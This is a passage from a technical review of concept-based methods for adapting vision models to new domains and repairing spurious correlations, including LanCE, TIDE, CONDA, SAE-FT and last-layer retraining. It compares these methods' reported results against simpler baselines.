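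3. Train a second SAE on the original model and match its features in the same way, to find out how many counterparts to expect when nothing has changed.
4. Remove the features without counterparts from each adapted model, and measure how much of the gain in accuracy disappears.

One way to match features is a method that Järve and colleagues developed to track them as a vision transformer trains. They rank images by a feature's activation in each model and correlate the two rankings, so a feature whose direction has rotated still matches if it responds to the same images. They do this with the original SAE and with a separately trained one, and keep the higher correlation. They also found that features can become easier to detect in a different layer during training, so the comparison should cover several layers. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) likewise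 compares two vision models by how their concepts respond to the same images.

Step 3 is needed because two SAEs trained on the same model can differ widely, as Fel and colleagues found. If half of the features had no counterpart after fine-tuning, this instability could explain most of the mismatch.

Using a single dictionary for both models would avoid the matching problem but could bias the result. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) trains one SAE on a language model's activations from before and after fine-tuning. Each feature has only one direction, so a rotated concept would probably appear as two features, one lost and one gained. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a crosscoder, which joins the two models' vectors for the same input into one longer vector before learning the dictionary. Each feature then has a separate direction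 in each model, which allows for rotation. But according to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), standard crosscoders tend to use their limited number of active features for what the models share, which would bias the result towards reuse. It therefore reserves part of the dictionary for the differences.

Step 4 is decisive because it tests whether the new features matter, which even a reliable count of them would not show. It compares the effect of removing the unmatched features with that of removing an equal number of equally active matched features. If removing the unmatched features eliminates much more of the gain, full fine-tuning depends on concepts that the original dictionary could not have supplied. If the two losses are similar, the new features have no special role in the gain, and an engineer has more reason to try adapting the model through its existing concepts.

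## Adapting a model to a new domain through its concepts

How an engineer can adapt a model depends on what is available from the new domain. Before a museum scans the animal drawings it plans to sort, it knows only the class names and the style of the drawings. A hospital with a new microscope can quickly collect unlabelled slides, but labelling them takes an expert's time. A concept-based method has to beat zero-shot CLIP when there are no pictures, accepting existing classifiers' predictions as they are when there are unlabelled pictures, and fine-tuning when there are labelled ones.

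### Class names only: rescaling a head's channels

The least demanding method uses SITH, which splits each attention head into channels and labels what each channel writes with a few weighted concepts. Gentile and colleagues strengthen the channels whose labels relate to the task and weaken the rest:

1. Decompose the text vector of every class name into concepts, after removing the class names from the vocabulary. Pool the concepts from all classes.
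2. Score each channel by how closely its own concepts match the pool:

R = Σₖ wₖ × (highest cosine similarity between concept k and any concept in the pool)

3. Multiply the channel's singular value by α = max(0.8, R + τ).

Here wₖ is the weight of concept k in the channel's label, and the constant τ determines which scores count as relevant. In an invented example for a flower task, τ is 0.6. A channel labelled "petals" (weight 0.4) and "spring garden" (0.3), whose similarities to the pool are 0.9 and 0.8, gets R = 0.60 and α = 1.20. A channel labelled "pickup truck" (0.5), with a similarity of 0.2, gets R + τ = 0.70, which the floor raises to 0.8, so no channel disappears completely.

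Zero-shot accuracy for OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 was:

| | Flowers | Aircraft | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 76.5% | 36.6% | 50.1% |
| Random scaling factors | 76.4% | 36.3% | 49.9% |
| Scaling by relevance | 77.5% | 36.9% | 50.9% |

The method beats random scaling on all three datasets, so the labels carry some useful information, but the gains are one point or less. By comparison, prompts trained on a few labelled pictures per class raised a smaller CLIP model's accuracy on the flower species used in training by 32 points.

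One likely reason for the small gains is that a channel can be relevant to a task without helping to separate its classes. A "petals" channel is relevant to flowers, but strengthening it raises the scores of nearly all flower classes together. Favouring channels whose writing directions match some class names much better than others would make more sense, and would not require concept labels.

The score R also depends on how well the concepts describe a channel. The five weights for the "pink red" direction in layer 23 add up to 0.91, while those for an "ocean beach" direction in layer 21 add up to only 0.49. If both labels were equally relevant to a task, the "pink red" channel would still score almost twice as high.

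### Class names and a description of the new style: LanCE

Often the classes stay the same but the style of the pictures changes. *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a concept bottleneck model trained only on photographs. The model may recognise apples by their red colour and waxy surface, which a pencil sketch lacks.

The researchers first checked whether CLIP can express such a shift in words. For each class, they subtracted the average vector of its photographs from the average vector of its sketches, then used a CLIP-based captioning method to describe the difference. The most frequent words concerned style, such as "sketch", or background, such as "white". The subtraction also works with text alone: subtracting "A photo of an apple" from "A sketch of an apple" gives a direction for the shift. Comparing concepts with this direction identifies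 "shiny, waxy surface texture" as more specific to the domain than "leaf around the stem".

Their method, LanCE, uses these text differences while it trains the bottleneck's final layer:

1. GPT-3.5 lists many visual domains, such as clip art and 3D renders.
2. For each domain p and class y, subtract the text vector for the class in the training domain from the one for the class in domain p. Call the difference Δt(p, y).
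3. Take the dot product of Δt with every concept vector. The result, â(p, y), estimates how the shift would change the concept scores.
4. Train the final weights W on the photographs with the loss

L = L_class + λ × (average of |W â(p, y)| over all domains and classes)

Suppose moving from photographs to sketches lowers the "red colour" score by 0.10 and leaves "round shape" unchanged. If the class "apple" gives these concepts weights of 3 and 2, the shift changes its score by 3 × (−0.10) + 2 × 0 = −0.30. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the weight on "red colour". But if the "pencil lines" score rises by 0.05 in sketches, training can also keep the weight on "red colour" and give "pencil lines" a weight of 6, which adds 0.30 and cancels the change. The paper calls its approach concept erasing, but the penalty limits only the combined effect on each class score, so "red colour"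 could still be one of the strongest concepts for apples.

Accuracy on the new domains, after training on photographs, was:

| | Birds in paintings | Animals in clip art | Animal sculptures | 3D renders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 52.8% | 90.3% | 82.1% | 66.3% |
| Linear classifier on CLIP | 61.4% | 86.8% | 74.4% | 63.8% |
| Concept bottleneck | 50.5% | 81.9% | 70.4% | 60.6% |
| Concept bottleneck with LanCE | 55.5% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 63.5% |

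LanCE improves the bottleneck's accuracy in the new domains by 1.8 to 5.3 points without lowering its accuracy on photographs. However, zero-shot CLIP, which was not trained on these photographs, is more accurate in three of the four new domains. Training the bottleneck on photographs made it less robust in those three, and LanCE recovers a fifth to a half of the lost accuracy. The bottleneck with LanCE beats zero-shot CLIP on paintings, but the plain linear classifier is almost six points better than the bottleneck there. A post-hoc bottleneck with ConceptNet concepts scored higher than this bottleneck, reaching 79.7% on sculptures with LanCE, but this was also below zero-shot CLIP.

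The corrected bottleneck is more attractive to an engineer who expects both photographs and other styles. It reaches 92.6% on the photographs that go with the 3D renders, compared with 71.8% for zero-shot CLIP.

The benefit may come from the text differences rather than the concepts. Each concept score is the similarity between the image vector and a concept's text vector, so W combined with the concept vectors is a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors. One could apply the same penalty to an ordinary linear classifier without concepts. Comparing the two classifiers would show what the bottleneck contributes besides readable weights.

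LanCE needs no images from the new domain, but it benefits from having a name for that domain. The paper's sample answer from GPT-3.5 includes clip art and 3D renders, two of the styles used for testing. A change of camera or hospital would be harder to describe in a short phrase.

### No target data: learning parts with TIDE

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, in *TIDE*, also train on one domain and test on others, but their model is ResNet-18, a convolutional network, so their results may not carry over to vision transformers. They reason that parts such as beaks and feathers remain recognisable when the style or background changes. The method, TIDE, prepares and uses part labels as follows:

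1. GPT-3.5 lists visible parts for each class, such as whiskers, ears and eyes for a cat.
2. An image generator draws one example of each class, and its attention maps show where the parts are. Matching the generator's internal features then locates the same parts in the real training pictures.
3. A heatmap method, GradCAM, shows where an ordinary ResNet-18 looks. TIDE keeps the parts that overlap strongly with those regions.
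4. The network learns to predict the class and its parts, and to make its heatmap for each part match the location from step 2.
5. A contrastive loss makes each part's features similar across altered copies of a picture:

L = max(0, d(f, f⁺) − d(f, f⁻) + 1)

In this formula, f contains the network's features for one part, f⁺ those for the same part in an altered copy, and f⁻ those for a different part in another picture. The distance d is Euclidean, so the loss is zero when f⁻ is at least 1 farther from f than f⁺ is.

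Agarwal and colleagues tested TIDE on PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained on each domain in turn, tested on the other three, and averaged the results:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class labels only | 49.4% |
| Adding part labels | 49.7% |
| Adding heatmap agreement | 49.9% |
| Adding the contrastive loss | 73.7% |
| Adding correction at test time | 80.0% |

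The best earlier method in the comparison reached 71.9%. On three other benchmarks, TIDE led by between 8.8 and 16.2 points. These are by far the largest gains from any concept-based method for unseen domains described here. However, recognising and locating parts seems to contribute little to accuracy by itself, since the two steps together add only 0.6 points in the table. In Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning, by contrast, directing a ViT's relevance towards the object produced most of the improvement.

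The contrastive loss, which combines part locations with altered copies of the training pictures, adds almost 24 points. The alterations include blurring, reducing the number of colours and extracting edges. Edge extraction turns a photograph into something like a line drawing, which helps prepare the model for sketches. Agarwal and colleagues do not compare this loss with the same loss applied to features of whole pictures, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the parts.

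TIDE uses concepts more directly when it corrects predictions at test time. For each part, it stores the average features from the training pictures. If the network labels a picture "guitar", TIDE compares the features attributed to strings and knobs with the stored averages. If they don't match, it masks the regions that supported "guitar" and classifies the picture again, up to ten times.

TIDE's correction step raised accuracy from 74.8% to 82.3% for a network trained on photographs and tested on sketches. TIDE accepted 72.2% of the network's initial answers, and 93.8% of those were right. It sent the other pictures for correction, and 52.5% of them ended with the correct label. This implies that only about a quarter of them had the right label at first, so a mismatch in the parts is a good warning of an error. Comparing this warning with a simple threshold on the network's confidence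 would show whether the parts are needed to detect errors.

### Unlabelled target data: CONDA

In *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) adapt a concept bottleneck after deployment, using batches of unlabelled images from the new domain. The bottleneck turns an image vector v into class scores W C v + b, where each row of C is a concept direction.

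A shift can cause errors in different parts of this formula. Noise may distort the concept scores C v. The weights W may rely on concepts that no longer go with the class, such as water for waterbirds. Or the list may lack a concept that the new domain requires. The method, CONDA, first guesses labels and then addresses each possibility:

1. **Guess the labels.** Zero-shot CLIP and a linear classifier trained on the old domain both predict each picture's class. CONDA uses the more confident prediction.
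2. **Align the concept scores.** Adjust C so that each picture's scores resemble those its guessed class had in the old domain. The loss for a picture is

log(D_own / D_other)

where D_own is the distance between its scores and the typical scores of the guessed class, and D_other is the average distance to the other classes. The distances take into account how much the scores vary and correlate within each class, and a separate penalty keeps C close to its original value.

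3. **Retrain the weights.** Hold C fixed and train W and b on the guessed labels, with a penalty that keeps most weights small or zero.
4. **Add concepts.** Learn a few extra directions, each with its own class weights. Penalties discourage overlap with existing concepts and favour directions that match groups of actual pictures, so that people have a better chance of naming them.

CONDA doesn't need images from the old domain, as long as the engineer saves the average and covariance of each class's concept scores before deployment.

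The researchers tested three kinds of bottleneck. The post-hoc one uses a general concept bank, another learns its concepts from data, and the third takes its concepts from GPT-3. The model was CLIP ViT-L/14 for Waterbirds and MetaShift, a more noise-resistant version of it for CIFAR-10, and BioMedCLIP for Camelyon17, a set of medical images from different hospitals. Accuracy in the new domain, averaged over classes, was:

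| | Waterbirds | MetaShift | CIFAR-10 with noise and blur | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 61.1% | 94.7% | 66.7% | 84.6% |
| Linear classifier | 54.1% | 80.4% | 84.1% | 93.7% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 32.0% | 84.5% | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| with CONDA | 60.7% | 93.7% | 84.4% | 91.2% |
| Learned concepts | 45.0% | 90.5% | 89.8% | 95.0% |
| with CONDA | 61.1% | 93.8% | 85.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-3 concepts | 46.2% | 83.7% | 81.2% | 91.8% |
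| with CONDA | 62.7% | 93.9% | 84.6% | 93.2% |

The paper's reported gain of up to 28% is the rise from 32.0% to 60.7% on Waterbirds. The starting score is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, which suggests that the bottleneck relied mostly on the background. After adaptation, the bottleneck is about as accurate as zero-shot CLIP.

The same happens throughout the Waterbirds and MetaShift columns. The bottlenecks start with very different scores, and CONDA brings them all to within about two points of zero-shot CLIP, which supplies many of the guessed labels. Adaptation makes a bottleneck worse when it starts better than both models that supply the guessed labels. For example, the bottleneck with learned concepts loses 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on Camelyon17. The simplest explanation is that CONDA trains the bottleneck to reproduce the guessed labels.

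An engineer who wants only accuracy could therefore use the guesses directly. CONDA is useful to someone who needs a classifier with readable concept weights and is willing to train it to copy a less readable one. CONDA's main comparison lists the two guessing models separately and omits the accuracy of their combined guesses, which would be the most informative baseline.

Choi and colleagues use "worst-group accuracy" to mean accuracy on the worst class, so their figures are not comparable with the usual four-group scores on Waterbirds. The post-hoc bottleneck's worst-class accuracy rose from 27.8% to 43.0%, while zero-shot CLIP scored 42.5% and the linear classifier 44.7%.

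Not every shift requires all the steps. On Waterbirds and MetaShift, retraining the weights alone did about as well as the full method or better, and aligning the concept scores had little effect. Under noise and similar low-level changes, alignment alone beat the full method. The Waterbirds and MetaShift results are consistent with the evidence that limited adaptation mostly reuses existing concepts. Together, the results give engineers a reason to start with the single step that suits the shift.

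### Labelled target data: SAE-FT

Fine-tuning on labelled images greatly improves a model's accuracy on the new task but can reduce its accuracy on other data. Training CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet made it much more accurate on that dataset but lowered its average accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet from 59.5% to 59.1%. SAE-FT, by Morelli and colleagues, is designed to prevent this loss by keeping the model close to the concepts it started with.

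The method begins by training a sparse autoencoder on the original model's image vectors for the training pictures. During fine-tuning, it compares each picture's original vector r⁰ with its current vector r, and the original SAE activations s⁰ with the current ones s. One penalty measures any change in the vector that the dictionary cannot describe:

L_resid = ‖(r − r⁰) − W_dec (s − s⁰)‖²

where W_dec is the SAE's decoder. The other penalises features that were inactive in the original model's representation of the same picture:

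L_new = (1/p) × (sum of |sₖ| over all features k with s⁰ₖ = 0)

where p is the number of features in the dictionary. Training minimises the ordinary classification loss plus a weighted sum of these two terms. The SAE itself doesn't change, and the finished classifier doesn't need it.

In the paper's illustration, CLIP mistakes a fire truck for a pickup truck, and fine-tuning corrects this by strengthening the concept "ladder" and weakening the concept "red paint". The following numbers are invented. The dictionary has four features with perpendicular directions of length 1, and the SAE keeps two features active. A fifth direction lies outside the dictionary.

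| | Ladder | Red paint | Street | Wheels | Outside dictionary | L_resid | L_new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Existing features reweighted | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New feature added | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4/4 = 0.10 |
| Change outside the dictionary | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0 |

Reweighting features incurs no penalty. Adding "street" incurs a penalty of 0.10, even though the dictionary can represent the change perfectly. Losing "red paint" is not penalized directly, but the SAE in this example always keeps two features, so another feature has to replace it, and that replacement is penalized. The experiments used 2,048 features, 16 of them active.

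The penalty is the same for useful and spurious new features. If the original model had failed to detect the hose on the truck, activating "hose" would be penalized as much as activating "street". SAE-FT therefore works best when CLIP already detects the relevant properties in each picture and only weights them incorrectly.

### How SAE-FT compares with a plain penalty

The shifted sets are ImageNet-R (art and cartoons), ImageNet-A (difficult photographs), ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the original test set. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the results were:

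| Method | ImageNet | Average on the four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| L2 penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% |

The L2 penalty on drift, ‖r − r⁰‖², uses no concepts, but it achieves 5.4 of the 5.5 points that SAE-FT gains over ordinary fine-tuning on the shifted sets. WiSE-FT, which averages weights, comes within 0.2 points. Restricting changes to the top 16 principal components also gives 64.5%.

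Morelli and colleagues describe the gains over direct penalties on drift as marginal. Varying the overall strength of SAE-FT's penalty moved its average between 64.3% and 64.7%, a wider range than its 0.1-point lead.

The choice of SAE matters much more. The average on the shifted sets falls to between 60.7% and 62.4% when the dictionary is half or double the size, or when 8 or 32 features are active instead of 16. These averages are all below that of the L2 penalty. The researchers did not retune the penalty strengths for these dictionaries, and doing so carefully might recover some of the loss. But the L2 penalty has only one setting and requires no dictionary.

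SAE-FT has a clearer advantage on iWildCam, a set of animal pictures from wildlife cameras. The test uses cameras from new locations and is scored by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and weights all species equally. The result is different on FMoW, a set of satellite images, where the score is accuracy on the worst group of shifted test images.

| Method | iWildCam, shifted test set | FMoW, shifted test set |
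|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 11.0 | 18.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.6 | 40.2% |
| L2 penalty | 34.7 | 42.8% |
| SAE-FT | 38.1 | 42.8% |

On iWildCam, SAE-FT scores 3.4 points higher than the L2 penalty. The SAE-FT score is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 1.6, and the paper reports no spread for the L2 result. The lead is promising but could partly reflect differences between runs. On the satellite images, the two methods tie.

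Morelli and colleagues suggest that SAE-FT helps on iWildCam because the original CLIP is weak there. The L2 penalty keeps every vector close to an unhelpful starting point, whereas SAE-FT allows large changes in the strength of existing features. This explanation is plausible, but CLIP also starts out weak on the satellite images, where SAE-FT has no advantage. Repeating the comparison on more specialised datasets, with several runs of each method, would show whether the wildlife result is typical.

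The two methods also tie, averaging 87.8% each, when a model trained on ImageNet classifies four other datasets without further training. On a texture dataset, SAE-FT scores 79.2% after fine-tuning, compared with 79.0% for the L2 penalty and 77.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

Morelli and colleagues see control over which features change as the main advantage of SAE-FT. About 78% of active features overlap between the original and SAE-FT models, compared with 67% for the L2 penalty. Some of this difference arises because L_new directly penalises a lack of overlap in the same dictionary. The paper's examples of individual pictures are more informative. The original CLIP labels a pirate ship "schooner", and its "schooner" feature is stronger than its "pirate ship" feature. After SAE-FT, both features remain active, but "pirate ship" is stronger and the label is correct. An auditor can see this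 change using the old dictionary, which is much harder to do after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Dictionaries outside their training pictures

For each task, Morelli and colleagues trained the SAE on pictures from that task's own training set, so the results on sketches and cartoons show that a constraint based on ImageNet pictures can help a ViT-B/16 classify pictures in other styles. Because the finished classifier makes its predictions without the SAE, these results don't show that the SAE's features keep their meaning in those styles.

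More direct tests have given mixed results. Chatzoudis and colleagues' shared dictionary for CLIP ViT-B/32 transferred poorly to aircraft, but Lim and colleagues' ImageNet dictionary for CLIP ViT-B/16 contained features useful for satellite images. So whether a dictionary can be reused depends on the new images as well as the model.

An engineer can do a first check with only unlabelled target pictures, measuring how well the dictionary reconstructs them and which features are active far more or less often than on the original pictures. Zeng and colleagues made a similar comparison for named concepts and found that the scores for "red color" differed more between photographs and sketches than the scores for "round shape" did. If the reconstructions are poor, the dictionary needs retraining on the target pictures before anyone uses it to adapt the model.

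## Checking a claimed gain against simpler methods

A paper on repair or adaptation usually leads with one number, such as a rise of 25 points in worst-group accuracy. Six questions help a reader decide how much that number is worth:

1. Which labels did the researchers use to choose the edit and tune its settings?
2. Did they try random edits of the same size?
3. Did they run the best method without concepts on the same model, with the same labels?
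4. What else got worse?
5. Does the gain hold on a second distribution shift?
6. How much does the result vary between runs?

For spurious correlations, the method to beat in question 3 is usually last-layer retraining, which involves no concepts and takes minutes.

### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a version called deep feature reweighting:

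1. Train a classifier on the biased data in the ordinary way, then discard its final layer.
2. Take held-out pictures with group labels, which give both the class and the cue (here the background). Keep every picture from the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others.
3. Run these pictures through the frozen network to get their features f, and fit a new final layer by minimising

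average of log(1 + exp(−y (w · f + b))) + λ (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

4. Repeat with ten random draws and average the resulting weights.

Here y is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The second term pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. In the balanced set, half the pictures of each bird type have a water background, so the background no longer helps predict the class.

This can only work if the network has learned to recognise the birds. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures with the usual 95% skew. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the original test pictures and 93.7% when the same birds were shown against plain grey. When training included no mismatched pictures, the two figures were 38.4% and 94%. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background. The class scores were also close to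 the sum of a score for the bird alone and a score for the background alone, and concept deletion relies on this kind of additivity.

Worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50, with the standard deviation over five runs where the paper gives one, was:

| Training | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA (hair colour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 74.9% ± 2.4 | 46.9% ± 2.8 |
| Just Train Twice (JTT) | Validation set, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% |
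| GroupDRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Last layer, balanced training pictures | Training and validation sets | 90.2% ± 0.8 | 80.7% ± 2.4 |
| Last layer, balanced held-out pictures | Validation set | 92.9% ± 0.2 | 88.3% ± 1.1 |

The method in the last row roughly matches GroupDRO but doesn't use group labels for the training set. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layers of a GroupDRO network and an ordinarily trained one, and got 90% and 91.1% on Waterbirds, respectively. GroupDRO had evidently improved the final layer rather than the features below it.

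The 92.9% comes from a convolutional network, so it isn't directly comparable to results from editing a CLIP vision transformer. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, including convolutional networks and transformers, and saw no qualitative difference between the two families. In both, models with higher ordinary accuracy also did better after last-layer retraining. Their best model, ConvNeXt Large, is also convolutional and reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports 91.3% on Waterbirds with CLIP's ConvNeXt encoder.

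The closest result for a ViT-B/16 comes from *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025), which edits the last layer. The edit raised worst-group accuracy from 89.3% to 93.6% on Waterbirds and from 94.1% to 95.4% on CelebA. Before the edit, the ViT was already close to the best repaired ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and ahead of it on CelebA.

CelebA scores for unrepaired models differ widely between two papers. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) reports the same 94.1% for an unrepaired ViT-B/16, whereas the best unrepaired model among the 78 from Izmailov and colleagues scored 51%. Architecture cannot explain the gap, because convolutional networks in the first paper also scored between 87% and 90%. The two papers probably differ in their tasks, groups or scoring, so their CelebA scores shouldn't be ranked together.

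For CLIP ViT-L/14, the most useful simpler method to compare against is prompt tuning, which trains a few input vectors and leaves the encoders unchanged. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) reports 86.5% on Waterbirds and 88.4% on CelebA, with fewer than 4,096 trained parameters and no group labels. The better head and channel edits reach 70% to 76% on Waterbirds with models of this size. Some of these edits have the advantage of needing no labelled images, but an engineer who has labelled bird images would do better to train on them. *SegDebias* (2025) uses segmentation at test time and needs neither training nor prior knowledge of the spurious cue. It reports the highest worst-group accuracy in its comparison on both datasets.

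### Labels hidden in the held-out set

Researchers had noticed that last-layer retraining helps even when the groups aren't deliberately balanced. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that the gain came from better group balance, which some methods produce without group labels. When the held-out images had the same group balance as the training set, retraining gave no gain over ordinary training.

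Balancing the classes is one example. If someone discards landbirds from the Waterbirds training set at random until both classes have 1,113 pictures, waterbirds on land grow from 1.2% of the set to 2.5%. Automatic feature reweighting goes further, giving each held-out picture a weight proportional to

β exp(−γ p)

where p is the probability that the original classifier gave the correct class, β is 1 divided by the number of held-out pictures in that class, and γ sets the strength. Suppose γ is 4. A duck in a forest with p = 0.20 then gets about 20 times the weight of a duck on a lake with p = 0.95. The classifier's own doubts stand in for the missing background labels.

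Tuning an edit on the standard Waterbirds validation set uses information about the test conditions that the training set lacks. Of the four benchmarks Hill and colleagues studied, Waterbirds is the only one whose standard validation images follow a different distribution from the training images, so they held out a fifth of the training set instead.

Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods in this field use group labels for tuning, including those that don't train on them. They advise training on any such labels. This applies directly to Locate-Then-Correct, the head-editing method that compares CLIP's right and wrong answers. It uses background labels for 4,795 pictures, enough for last-layer retraining, but the only trained methods Yeo and colleagues compared it with were ordinary training, JTT and contrastive adapters.

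### What a control has to match

In one case, removing ten random heads raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy by ten points, so a gain from editing heads proves little without a random control. The control should change as many units as the real edit, in the same layers and with similar activity, because switching off inactive features does nothing. It is better to repeat the control with several random selections, since the spread of results shows how often a random edit would match the claimed gain.

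Hill and colleagues' study shows why the principle applies to more than edits. They had expected retraining to work because of how features cluster during training, an idea plausible enough to test at length. To separate this explanation from the effect of group balance, they used a control that kept the retraining but removed the difference in balance. The equivalent control for a concept method keeps every step and replaces only the named concepts, for example with random directions in a drift penalty or random concept pictures in an augmentation.

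### Costs and second shifts

Simple methods can also reduce average accuracy. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, last-layer retraining lowered it from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. These averages weight each group by its share of the training data. A concept edit that improved worst-group accuracy by less but didn't reduce accuracy elsewhere might be preferable if mismatched pictures are rare.

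In a harsher case, they tried to make an ImageNet ResNet-50 rely more on shape and less on texture by retraining its last layer on Stylized ImageNet, whose pictures keep the shapes but lose the original textures. On pictures with conflicting cues, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Mixing ordinary pictures into the retraining set kept most of the gain in shape bias (30.6%) and nearly all the accuracy (74.5%). Reporting shape bias alone would have made the first version look better.

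Gains on Waterbirds can also reverse on another dataset. In Yeo and colleagues' comparison, JTT lifted a small classifier on CLIP ViT-L/14 from 62.5% to 81.6%. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) tested JTT with the same size of encoder on Living-17, a set of animal classes with shifted subtypes:

| Worst-group accuracy, CLIP ViT-L/14 | Living-17 | BAR (human actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 48.0% | 81.7% |
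| Ordinary training | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| JTT | 78.7% | 90.2% |
| Contrastive adapters | 80.0% | – |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | 85.0% | 91.5% |

JTT and contrastive adapters both perform worse than ordinary training on Living-17, and the best method improves on it by one point. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical images and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

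### How large is the spread?

Final accuracy is a better basis for comparison than the size of the gain, because the gain depends on the starting point. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the weight decay of their Waterbirds ResNet-50, a routine training setting, from 0.001 to 0.01, worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 24.1%. Last-layer retraining then raised the network with lower weight decay by 18 points, to 92.9%, and the one with higher weight decay by 64 points, to 88.0%. The network that gained more still had lower worst-group accuracy.

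Variation between runs also depends on the model. On CelebA, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* reports a standard deviation of 0.5 points for ViT-B/16 and 3.9 for the much smaller ViT-Ti/16. Even a linear classifier on fixed features can vary between runs. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) notes that stochastic gradient descent can find very different solutions, some with higher worst-group accuracy than others.

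If two methods have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ over independent runs, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of

√(s₁² + s₂²)

For the last-layer edit of ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds, the spread of the gain is √(1.95² + 0.89²) = 2.1 points, and the gain is 4.3 points. A reader would want several runs before trusting a gain of that size, because averaging n runs of each method divides the spread by √n.

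An edit to a fixed model has no training seed, but its results still vary when the procedure is repeated. Different people choose different heads, a language model returns different phrases, and a new seed can change half of a sparse dictionary. An error bar captures this variation only if it comes from repeating the whole procedure, including the human choices, rather than from scoring the same edit five times.

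### What Waterbirds cannot test

Izmailov and colleagues retrained only the last layer of networks that had never trained on Waterbirds. An ImageNet ResNet-50 reached 88.2%. A ConvNeXt Large trained on the larger ImageNet-22k reached 94.0%, and fine-tuning it on Waterbirds beforehand added only 0.3 points. Many of the same bird types are classes in ImageNet-22k, so the network had already learned the features. The researchers conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of feature learning. It mainly tests whether a method weights existing features sensibly, so it suits repair by deletion but is weak evidence that a method teaches a model new concepts.

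The dataset has other weaknesses. Its birds are pasted into the images, some species labels are wrong, and there are only two classes, so a general preference for one answer can look like a repair. Reported averages are also hard to compare. For zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14, *SegDebias* and Yeo and colleagues report similar worst-group accuracy (45.3% and 44.5%) but very different average accuracy (84.4% and 72.3%). The difference probably comes from different CLIP weights or a different weighting of the groups, either of which would change the gap between average and worst-group accuracy that many papers report.

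CelebA is no more reliable as a second test for zero-shot models. Yeo and colleagues left it out because they found no significant gender bias in zero-shot CLIP, but *SegDebias* reports a 15-point gap between average and worst-group performance.

Another problem is that earlier tests of spurious cues mostly targeted those used by models trained on ImageNet, while CLIP learned from web pictures and relies on different cues. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced the CounterAnimal dataset to expose the cues CLIP uses. The dataset has many classes, so favouring one of two answers no longer helps.

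Three of the four edits that Yeo and colleagues tried on this dataset did worse than unedited CLIP, so it is a valuable second test for anything tuned on Waterbirds. It is less controlled than Waterbirds, because its photographs of usual and unusual surroundings may differ in more than the background.

### Do sparse features beat plain vectors?

The same demand for simple baselines has divided researchers working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on probing, which means training a small classifier to detect a property from a model's internal state. They used 113 yes-or-no text tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B.

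Their SAE probe selects the features whose average activation differs most between the two answers and fits a logistic regression to them. It is compared with methods including logistic regression on the original vectors, nearest neighbours and small neural networks. For each task, the researchers chose the best method on validation data and scored it on test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. This prevents SAE probes from looking better merely because someone tried many of them and reported the best test score.

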